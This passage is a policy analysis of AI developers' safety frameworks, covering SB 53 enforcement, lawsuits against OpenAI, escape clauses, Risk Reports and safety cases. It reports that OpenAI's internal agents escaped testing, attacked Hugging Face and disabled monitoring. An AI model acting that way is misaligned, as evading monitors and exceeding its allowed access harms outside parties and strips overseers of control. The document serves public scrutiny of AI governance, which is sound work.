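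Despite this separation, the law may still apply to the RSP, at least partly. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and a prosecutor could argue that the RSP fits this description. The ban on misleading statements also covers anything a developer says, in any document, about how it manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic would therefore take a legal risk if it claimed in the RSP to have safeguards it lacked. Dropping a promise about the future is different, because doing so does not make any statement about Anthropic's current safeguards false.

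### GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its Preparedness Framework, and therefore the law, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

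The dispute centers on OpenAI's reading of the framework as requiring these safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said its proxy tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already ranked first in the world on tests of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also saw no ambiguity in the wording.

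OpenAI's openness about the ambiguity doesn't settle the legal question. If a court accepted the critics' reading, the good-faith exception might protect OpenAI's statement that it had complied, but would not obviously excuse the missing safeguards. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by adding the condition to its framework before the release and publishing a reason within 30 days. That change would have given the company a much stronger claim to have followed its rules, though it would not have made the model safer.

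Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, made a similar point when he called the alleged violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company only has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, change it as needed, and not violate it or lie about it.

OpenAI rated GPT‑5.3‑Codex "High" for cybersecurity as a precaution. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold. Anthropic likewise activated ASL-3 without proof that Opus 4 needed it. The law may discourage such caution, because a developer that declares a threshold crossed takes on a duty it can be fined for neglecting. In a doubtful case it can avoid that duty by staying silent, unless its framework also covers models that might have crossed the threshold.

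The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public ruling has settled what the framework required.

A second accusation followed in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Calvin and Johnston both told Fortune (2026) that an internal model involved in the attack appeared to meet OpenAI's definition of "Critical" cyber ability. Calvin said the framework required OpenAI to put certain safeguards in place before developing such a model any further. OpenAI gave no model that rating until 1 September. The two men were judging from outside, and a court would also need to know what OpenAI's tests had shown in July. But if Calvin and Johnston are right, OpenAI's late declaration could have delayed safeguards that its own framework required.

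### The attorneys general and OpenAI

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had already obtained safety promises from OpenAI in another way, during its 2025 restructuring into a more conventional company. Both offices had a say in the restructuring because OpenAI began as a charity. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced in October 2025 that he had secured concessions to ensure, among other things, that "safety will be prioritized" (California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)).

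Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, set more specific conditions. On safety and security, the new company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can require further safeguards or halt a release, even if the release would be permissible under OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

The committee's power goes further than SB 53 in one respect, because it can stop a release that satisfies the framework, while the law can punish only a release that breaks it. But the committee belongs to OpenAI's own nonprofit, so its independence depends on its members. Some outsiders doubt that it is independent enough. According to the Economic Security Project, a coalition asked Bonta to examine whether the nonprofit's governance and its adherence to the restructuring agreement protected sufficiently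 against conflicts of interest.

On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, accusing it of developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. This claim includes an allegation that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing. The second is that unsafe testing created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community. No court has ruled on either claim.

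The first claim suggests that a vague assurance may not protect a developer from a lawsuit. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its tests under strict controls and constant oversight, when it had ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). "Strict controls" is about as vague as the sentence in the example, yet the state is treating it as a factual claim it can show to be false.

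A court order to change its testing could matter much more to OpenAI than the fines, which are unlikely to worry the company. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both named defendants, the fines would total $400,000. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and to change how it operates. If a court ordered such changes, OpenAI could not simply pay and carry on as before.

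The case also shows that candor can be risky for a developer. Bonta cites OpenAI's own report that its internal agents had disabled monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Other developers may conclude that they should publish less, but silence is risky too. Bonta's office complains that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, describes this as an accusation of stonewalling.

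OpenAI replied that it had investigated the incidents extensively and openly, and that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major developer has identified. A few days earlier, four nonprofits had filed a broader case. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of violating the same law, and ask for court orders rather than money. Private groups cannot sue for SB 53's penalties, so the Unfair Competition Law may give them another way to challenge a developer's safety practices.

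### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" on 29 September 2026. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that the companies promised "robust internal controls" in the accord, which is described in its text as a statement of principles. The Associated Press reported that the accord also provides for an outside auditor and a board committee at each company.

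The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding. If a company appointed a deferential auditor or ignored the auditor's findings, outsiders could only complain, much as they did when Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment.

In the same week, Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena for information as part of a wider inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. The accord is more demanding than SB 53 on paper in one respect, because it calls for audits. But it gives no outsider the power to obtain documents from an unwilling company.

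California and the federal government also have different aims for AI policy. Trump has opposed slowing AI development and signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so Congress could replace enforceable frameworks with something closer to the accord.

### Whether enforcement makes the rules legitimate

Outside enforcement addresses some of the complaints about self-made rules. When Habryka and Karnofsky disagreed about who counted as an insider, nobody outside Anthropic could settle the question. If the same words appear in a framework that SB 53 covers, a judge with no stake in releasing a model can interpret them, and the company can only argue for the reading it prefers. Tyler and Blader found that employees were more likely to accept rules when they thought the procedures were fair, and outsiders may well react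 the same way.

Legislators have also given the frameworks some democratic backing by requiring them. That backing is fairly weak because SB 53 leaves the most important choices to the developer, including how dangerous a model must be before safeguards apply. People who think a company has set this threshold too high will not accept it more readily just because the state can punish the company for breaking its own rules. They may even think the law makes a bad rule look respectable.

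The enforcer must also appear fair. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Los Angeles Times credits the funding with helping to turn the state's deficit into a surplus. The state therefore has reasons to go easy on both companies, which makes Bonta's lawsuit a more credible sign of independence. But he is also an elected politician who may gain from confronting an unpopular company. OpenAI's complaint that he singled it out will look stronger if other developers had similar incidents and he doesn't act against them.

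Some attorneys general and nonprofits already consider the frameworks inadequate and are asking for limits that the companies did not write. In September 2026 Bonta joined attorneys general from both parties in asking Congress to regulate large AI models and their developers (California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). The nonprofits that sued in November want courts to change how five developers behave.

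## Ways to keep a commitment firm and open to revision

Under SB 53, a developer may rewrite its framework at any time, as long as it explains any material change within 30 days. This lets a company correct a bad rule, but also drop a good one that has become expensive. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in governments and in people trying to save money. Their results help us judge the arrangements AI developers have tried.

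### Commitment against flexibility

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) explains why a sensible government abandons a plan that was right at the time. In one example, the government would prefer that nobody built on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for dams there. But if people build houses, protecting them becomes the better choice. People foresee this and build, and the government ends up paying for the dams.

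A pause commitment has the same weakness. A company promises to stop if its safeguards are late, partly so that staff will build them early. But once the model exists and the safeguards are late, releasing the model may look better than stopping, and staff who expect this have less reason to hurry.

Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that anyone can see when one is broken, and a slow process for changing them except in emergencies. They suggested that a legislature could delay new rules by two years. With that delay, an official can't escape a current difficulty by changing the rules. Anthropic, by contrast, can publish a change to its policy on the day the change takes effect.

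A rule that nobody can change quickly does harm when circumstances differ from what its writers expected. Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos studied this trade-off in *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006). In their model, someone decides today how much she may spend tomorrow. Tomorrow she will know how badly she needs the money, but she will also care too little about the future. They found that under fairly general conditions the best rule lets her spend any amount up to a fixed limit and no more, however great her need.

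To place the limit, let θ measure her need. Let β, a number between 0 and 1, measure how much she will care about the future tomorrow, compared with how much she thinks right today. The limit should start to bind at a need of θ*, where

θ* = β × (average need in all cases where the need is at least θ*)

Suppose her need is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2. If β is 0.9, the limit binds once her need reaches about 1.64, so she decides freely in nearly two-thirds of cases. If β is 0.8, it binds from about 1.33, and she decides freely in a third. If β is two-thirds or less, the best rule leaves her no freedom.

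For an AI developer, need is how much good a quick release would actually do. Deadlines lower β, the weight managers give to later harm. The more they discount that harm, the less a rule should leave to their judgement. The limit will also block some worthwhile releases, because people writing a rule in advance can't tell real needs from claimed ones.

Amador and colleagues assume that people obey the limit. In *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement* (2022), Marina Halac and Pierre Yared instead model a government that can break its deficit limit and is deterred only by a penalty of limited size. They find that a breach should bring the largest penalty available. A limit that the government will sometimes break makes sense only if penalties are weak and extreme needs are rare. If such needs are common, a looser limit that the government always obeys works better.

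### Pricing an exit

An invented example shows what an escape clause can add. A developer loses 2, 5 or 12 units of value by keeping a rule, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. It loses 8 units by breaking the rule, through damaged trust and legal trouble. If the rule has no exceptions, the developer keeps it when keeping it would lose 2 or 5 units, but breaks it when the loss would be 12, which happens one time in ten.

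A clause could let the developer depart from the rule openly if it accepts consequences such as a delay, an outside review and a public admission.

| Price of the clause | Keeping costs 2 (60%) | Keeping costs 5 (30%) | Keeping costs 12 (10%) | Developer's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clause | Keep | Keep | Break | 3.5 |
| 1 | Use clause | Use clause | Use clause | 1.0 |
| 7 | Keep | Keep | Use clause | 3.4 |
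| 10 | Keep | Keep | Break | 3.5 |

If using the clause costs 7, the developer keeps the rule as often as before, never breaks it, and saves only 0.1 on average. Outsiders gain more than the developer does, because any departure follows steps they know in advance and part of the 7 can fund something useful, such as extra monitoring. At a price of 1, using the clause costs less than keeping the rule even on an ordinary day, so the developer always uses it. At 10, breaking the rule costs less than using the clause, so the developer never uses it. Any price between 5 and 8 avoids both problems.

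The right penalty for using an escape clause can change. If people grow used to broken promises and a developer loses only 6 from a breach, a clause with a penalty of 7 becomes useless. Most developers can also avoid a rule by amending it. If a developer loses 3 by amending the rule, it will do so 40% of the time and never use the clause. An escape clause therefore needs an amendment procedure that carries a larger penalty than the clause itself.

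Halac and Yared's result, which seems to count against any exit with a lighter penalty than a breach, comes from a model in which nobody can check whether the government's need is real. In *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (2020), they allowed for audits and found that, if audits are cheap enough, the best arrangement is a limit with an escape clause for any government that submits to an audit.

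The example counts only the developer's own losses. If a departure could do enormous harm to outsiders, they would want the developer to keep the rule even at a loss of 12, and a clause with a penalty of 7 would be far too lenient for them.

### Admitting that scaling is no longer safe

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) includes an escape clause with demanding conditions. A developer may continue scaling in some circumstances if it believes that other developers' scaling poses an unacceptable risk and has exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive campaigning for regulation. It must then tell its employees, board and state authorities that it is using the clause and that its own scaling is no longer safe. It must describe the danger as immediate and be accountable for the decision. It must also keep testing its models and work with governments on limits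 that would bind every developer.

OpenAI's clause of April 2025 creates nearly the opposite incentive to METR's. OpenAI must check that loosening its requirements does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, which gives it a reason to find that the risk is small. METR's clause requires a developer to admit that the risk is large, but it does not list the general public among those the developer must tell, so a company could comply in private meetings.

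Anthropic replaced its own version of the clause in February 2026 without having used it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that he does not expect a developer's use of such a clause to cause the productive public alarm that many people imagine. When tests cannot clearly show that a model is dangerous, a company announcing an emergency would have little evidence to point to, and other developers would learn that they could drop a commitment without causing concern. He now thinks METR's wording was based on overestimates of what tests would reveal and how willing policymakers would be to treat AI as dangerous until proven safe.

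If he is right, the price is close to 1, but it could also be too high. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on the company's own incident report, so lawyers would probably warn any developer against telling a state official that its models pose an immediate catastrophic risk. That admission might badly hurt a company in court even if it barely affected its standing with the public.

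Karnofsky thinks that Anthropic should pause alone in some future circumstances, and he has a private document describing them. He is unwilling to turn it into a commitment, because the right decision would depend on the politics at the time and on what evidence other people found convincing. Habryka urged him to publish it. A published list would not bind anyone, but outsiders could cite it if those circumstances arrived and Anthropic did not pause.

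### Promises that depend on competitors

A developer can make a promise conditional, so that it no longer applies when competitors are careless. Karnofsky regards Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay as signals of intention, and expects little harm or good from them. He resisted stronger wording because Anthropic often cannot tell what safeguards its competitors use or how capable their unreleased models are. If it promised to pause unless it had evidence that competitors were careful, it might have to stop just because they had published nothing. He says that if Anthropic found strong assurance against misalignment, it would say so publicly or offer the evidence in private. If every developer did the same, he thinks, such promises could do much to prevent a race to the bottom.

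Developers can avoid some of this difficulty by tying changes to a commitment to a condition that everyone can see. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* proposed that Anthropic release no new model at its Opus or Mythos level until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or another company plausibly caught up with Claude Opus 5.5. Anyone can see whether OpenAI has released a model, but a promise about releases does not slow training inside the company.

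Shared standards might do more. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes what OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want such standards to contain. Each company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards whenever its models were about to pass a set capability threshold. The standards would also limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. OpenAI thinks society should decide these limits, which could change as confidence in safety techniques grew. OpenAI argues that careful companies would then no longer be at a disadvantage. It says that it put itself at a competitive disadvantage when it paused its own training without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards.

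OpenAI suggests comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, together with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published scores come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits. Unless someone settles how to measure models and who enforces the limits, a developer could stay under a threshold by measuring its models differently.

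### Goals that the developer grades itself

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". One is to keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for threats from insiders, both human and AI. Another is to publish proposals for a "regulatory ladder", a set of government policies that become stricter as risk increases.

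When Anthropic drew up the Roadmap, staff asked who would do the work, whether those people thought it feasible, and what might make the company regret the promise. Anthropic may change a goal, but it says it will try not to weaken one simply because it cannot carry it out. It is sensible to distinguish revising a goal after learning something new from revising it after failing to meet it, but Anthropic itself decides which has happened.

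Anthropic has made one encouraging revision to the Roadmap. After launching its long-shot research projects, it replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals for the projects.

Critics reply that a company is not bound by goals it can miss without consequences. Habryka argued of the old policy that a company has not committed to something if it can change it at any time, and the argument applies even more strongly to a goal that is openly nonbinding. GovAI objects that Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so it is "grading its own homework".

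Karnofsky answers that staff never gave up all their other objectives for the old policy either, even though missing its targets could have stopped the company from training models. He accepts that the threat is now weaker and hopes that more specific and realistic goals will make up for it. In the example's terms, if the embarrassment of missing a goal is 3, Anthropic will meet the goals whose burden is 2 and miss those whose burden is 5. The Roadmap could then help get less burdensome work done on time, but it could not replace a rule about when to stop.

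### Risk Reports and outside reviewers

Requiring a developer to explain departures from a commitment can also make them less likely. Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Karnofsky recalls that when colleagues later discussed exempting a customer from the classifiers or changing how they worked, someone would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This discouraged them from weakening the safeguards, although it didn't forbid any particular change.

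Risk Reports extend this practice by requiring Anthropic to address any gap between its own measures and those it recommends to the whole industry. If it goes ahead with a high-risk model, it must document how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. This resembles METR's escape clause, but the admission would appear in a regular report and might attract less attention.

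Karnofsky also expects staff to be more honest in a Risk Report because finding a high risk no longer stops the company's work. He concedes that nothing in the policy forces a report to be good. He relies on outsiders to compare different companies' reports and press those with the worst ones to improve. They can do this only if other companies also publish reports.

Outside reviewers are meant to provide a stronger check. They see the full report or a lightly redacted one and publish their assessment of Anthropic's reasoning and decisions. If a heavily redacted report on a very capable model triggers the review, they also assess whether the redactions materially change the report's conclusions.

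Anthropic made review compulsory only in narrow circumstances, and Karnofsky gives several reasons. If a reviewer criticised the company unreasonably, it would be hard to respond, because the evidence would be confidential and the public would trust the reviewer more. Anthropic also had very little experience of such reviews. Suitable reviewers are scarce, since many Anthropic employees have friends at the nonprofits that could do the work and may become major donors to them. He thinks the trigger for compulsory review should ideally have come somewhat earlier, and says it didn't partly because of a lack of time. GovAI replies that Anthropic could help create suitable organisations, for example by committing in advance to work with them.

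The early results are limited but encouraging. When Anthropic issued version 3.0, it had run only a partial pilot covering one of its four areas of risk. METR later reviewed a Risk Report's section on automated research. It found the evidence inadequate and one reported survey result inaccurate, but agreed with the conclusion. Readers could hardly have discovered those faults from Anthropic's own account. METR developed the idea of such policies with Karnofsky in 2023, so it knows the subject unusually well but is not a complete outsider.

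In version 3.2, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust more power over these reviews. The Trust can request a review at any time without first showing that anyone has broken a rule, which matters when tests are ambiguous. The reviewers need the Trust's approval. The company must also brief the Trust regularly, which helps the Trust learn about problems it may want reviewed.

The Trust and the board must also approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on the danger already created by competitors. Of Anthropic's current rules, this comes closest to an escape clause that is hard to use, because the company may go ahead but has to persuade two other bodies first. But asking for a review does not stop a release. The board could also remove the Trust's powers by amending the policy that grants them, which requires consulting the Trust but not getting its consent. As of late May 2026, Anthropic's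 public log of policy updates listed no review requested by the Trust, although the company might not record such requests there.

### Amending a rule in the open

A redline is a copy of a document that marks every deletion and addition. It saves readers from comparing two long texts and makes them less likely to miss an unannounced change. By the end of May 2026, Anthropic's policy page listed redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but none for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0.

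In version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic dropped its promise to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3. A redline would have shown the deletion immediately. A redline of version 3.0 would have been less useful because the company had rewritten the whole policy. It published a long explanation instead.

Revising the policy openly has already improved it. Readers pointed out two unclear passages in version 3.0, and Anthropic clarified both about five weeks later. But readers could comment only after the new policy had taken effect. If it had taken effect after a delay, as Kydland and Prescott proposed, they could have objected while the old rule was still in force.

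The effort needed to amend Anthropic's policy has varied unhelpfully. Karnofsky spent a year getting version 3.0 adopted, but Anthropic excluded threats from sophisticated insiders from its security standard only eight days before the standard took effect. A small amendment made just before an obligation takes effect can free a company from it as effectively as a complete rewrite, with much less debate.

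A developer could reduce this problem by letting stricter rules take effect at once and looser ones only after, say, 90 days. Emergency exceptions could require the Trust's consent. The company could still correct a bad rule, but it could not easily loosen one to release a model next week.

### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI has proposed keeping the basic duty fixed while letting the evidence needed to meet it change. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Companies in aviation,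 nuclear power and other dangerous industries already use safety cases.

The Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure:

1. The training team argues that its methods discourage bad behaviour, that the model cannot escape its test environment, and that monitors would catch misconduct.
2. A colleague writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The team has to respond.
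3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time during training, the run pauses automatically.
5. If someone finds a flaw that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, a plan for pausing all the affected runs takes effect immediately.

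Internal overseers would see the safety case, and auditors would get enough access to check it. The leaders in charge would answer for it in their performance reviews. After a serious incident, OpenAI would publish the findings of its investigation.

Requiring a safety case changes what happens when the evidence is unclear. Under a simple threshold rule, a developer can continue unless tests show that its model is dangerous, so work goes on when nobody can show whether the training is safe. A safety-case rule would stop the work until someone can show that it is. New evidence can also halt a run without anyone having to amend the policy.

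OpenAI had already acted similarly in August, when it kept its largest planned training run on hold while smaller runs provided more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It also kept a significant number of other workloads paused until it could move them to environments that met its new security requirements. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. The company acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases. These are OpenAI's own statements, and they do not establish how strong its safety cases are.

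OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation will be hard. The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that its guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and exclude internal and external deployment. thezvi thought the plan would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully implemented it, but was unsure it would be enough.

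The veto is also weaker if the people who hold it think alike. Suppose each of three leaders has a 50% chance of stopping a run that ought to stop. The run goes ahead 12.5% of the time if they judge independently, but 50% of the time if they all follow the same view. All three work for a company that loses money when training stops, so their judgements are probably not independent.

Karnofsky's objection to Anthropic's old policy applies here too, because a team whose training run depends on a safety case will want to find that the training is safe. He prefers Risk Reports, which are supposed to describe the risk whatever it is. But a company can publish an alarming Risk Report and carry on, while under OpenAI's plan an unconvincing safety case is supposed to stop the run. OpenAI relies largely on the dissent report to counter the pressure on the team. This will work only if staff can write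 a damaging report without harming their careers.
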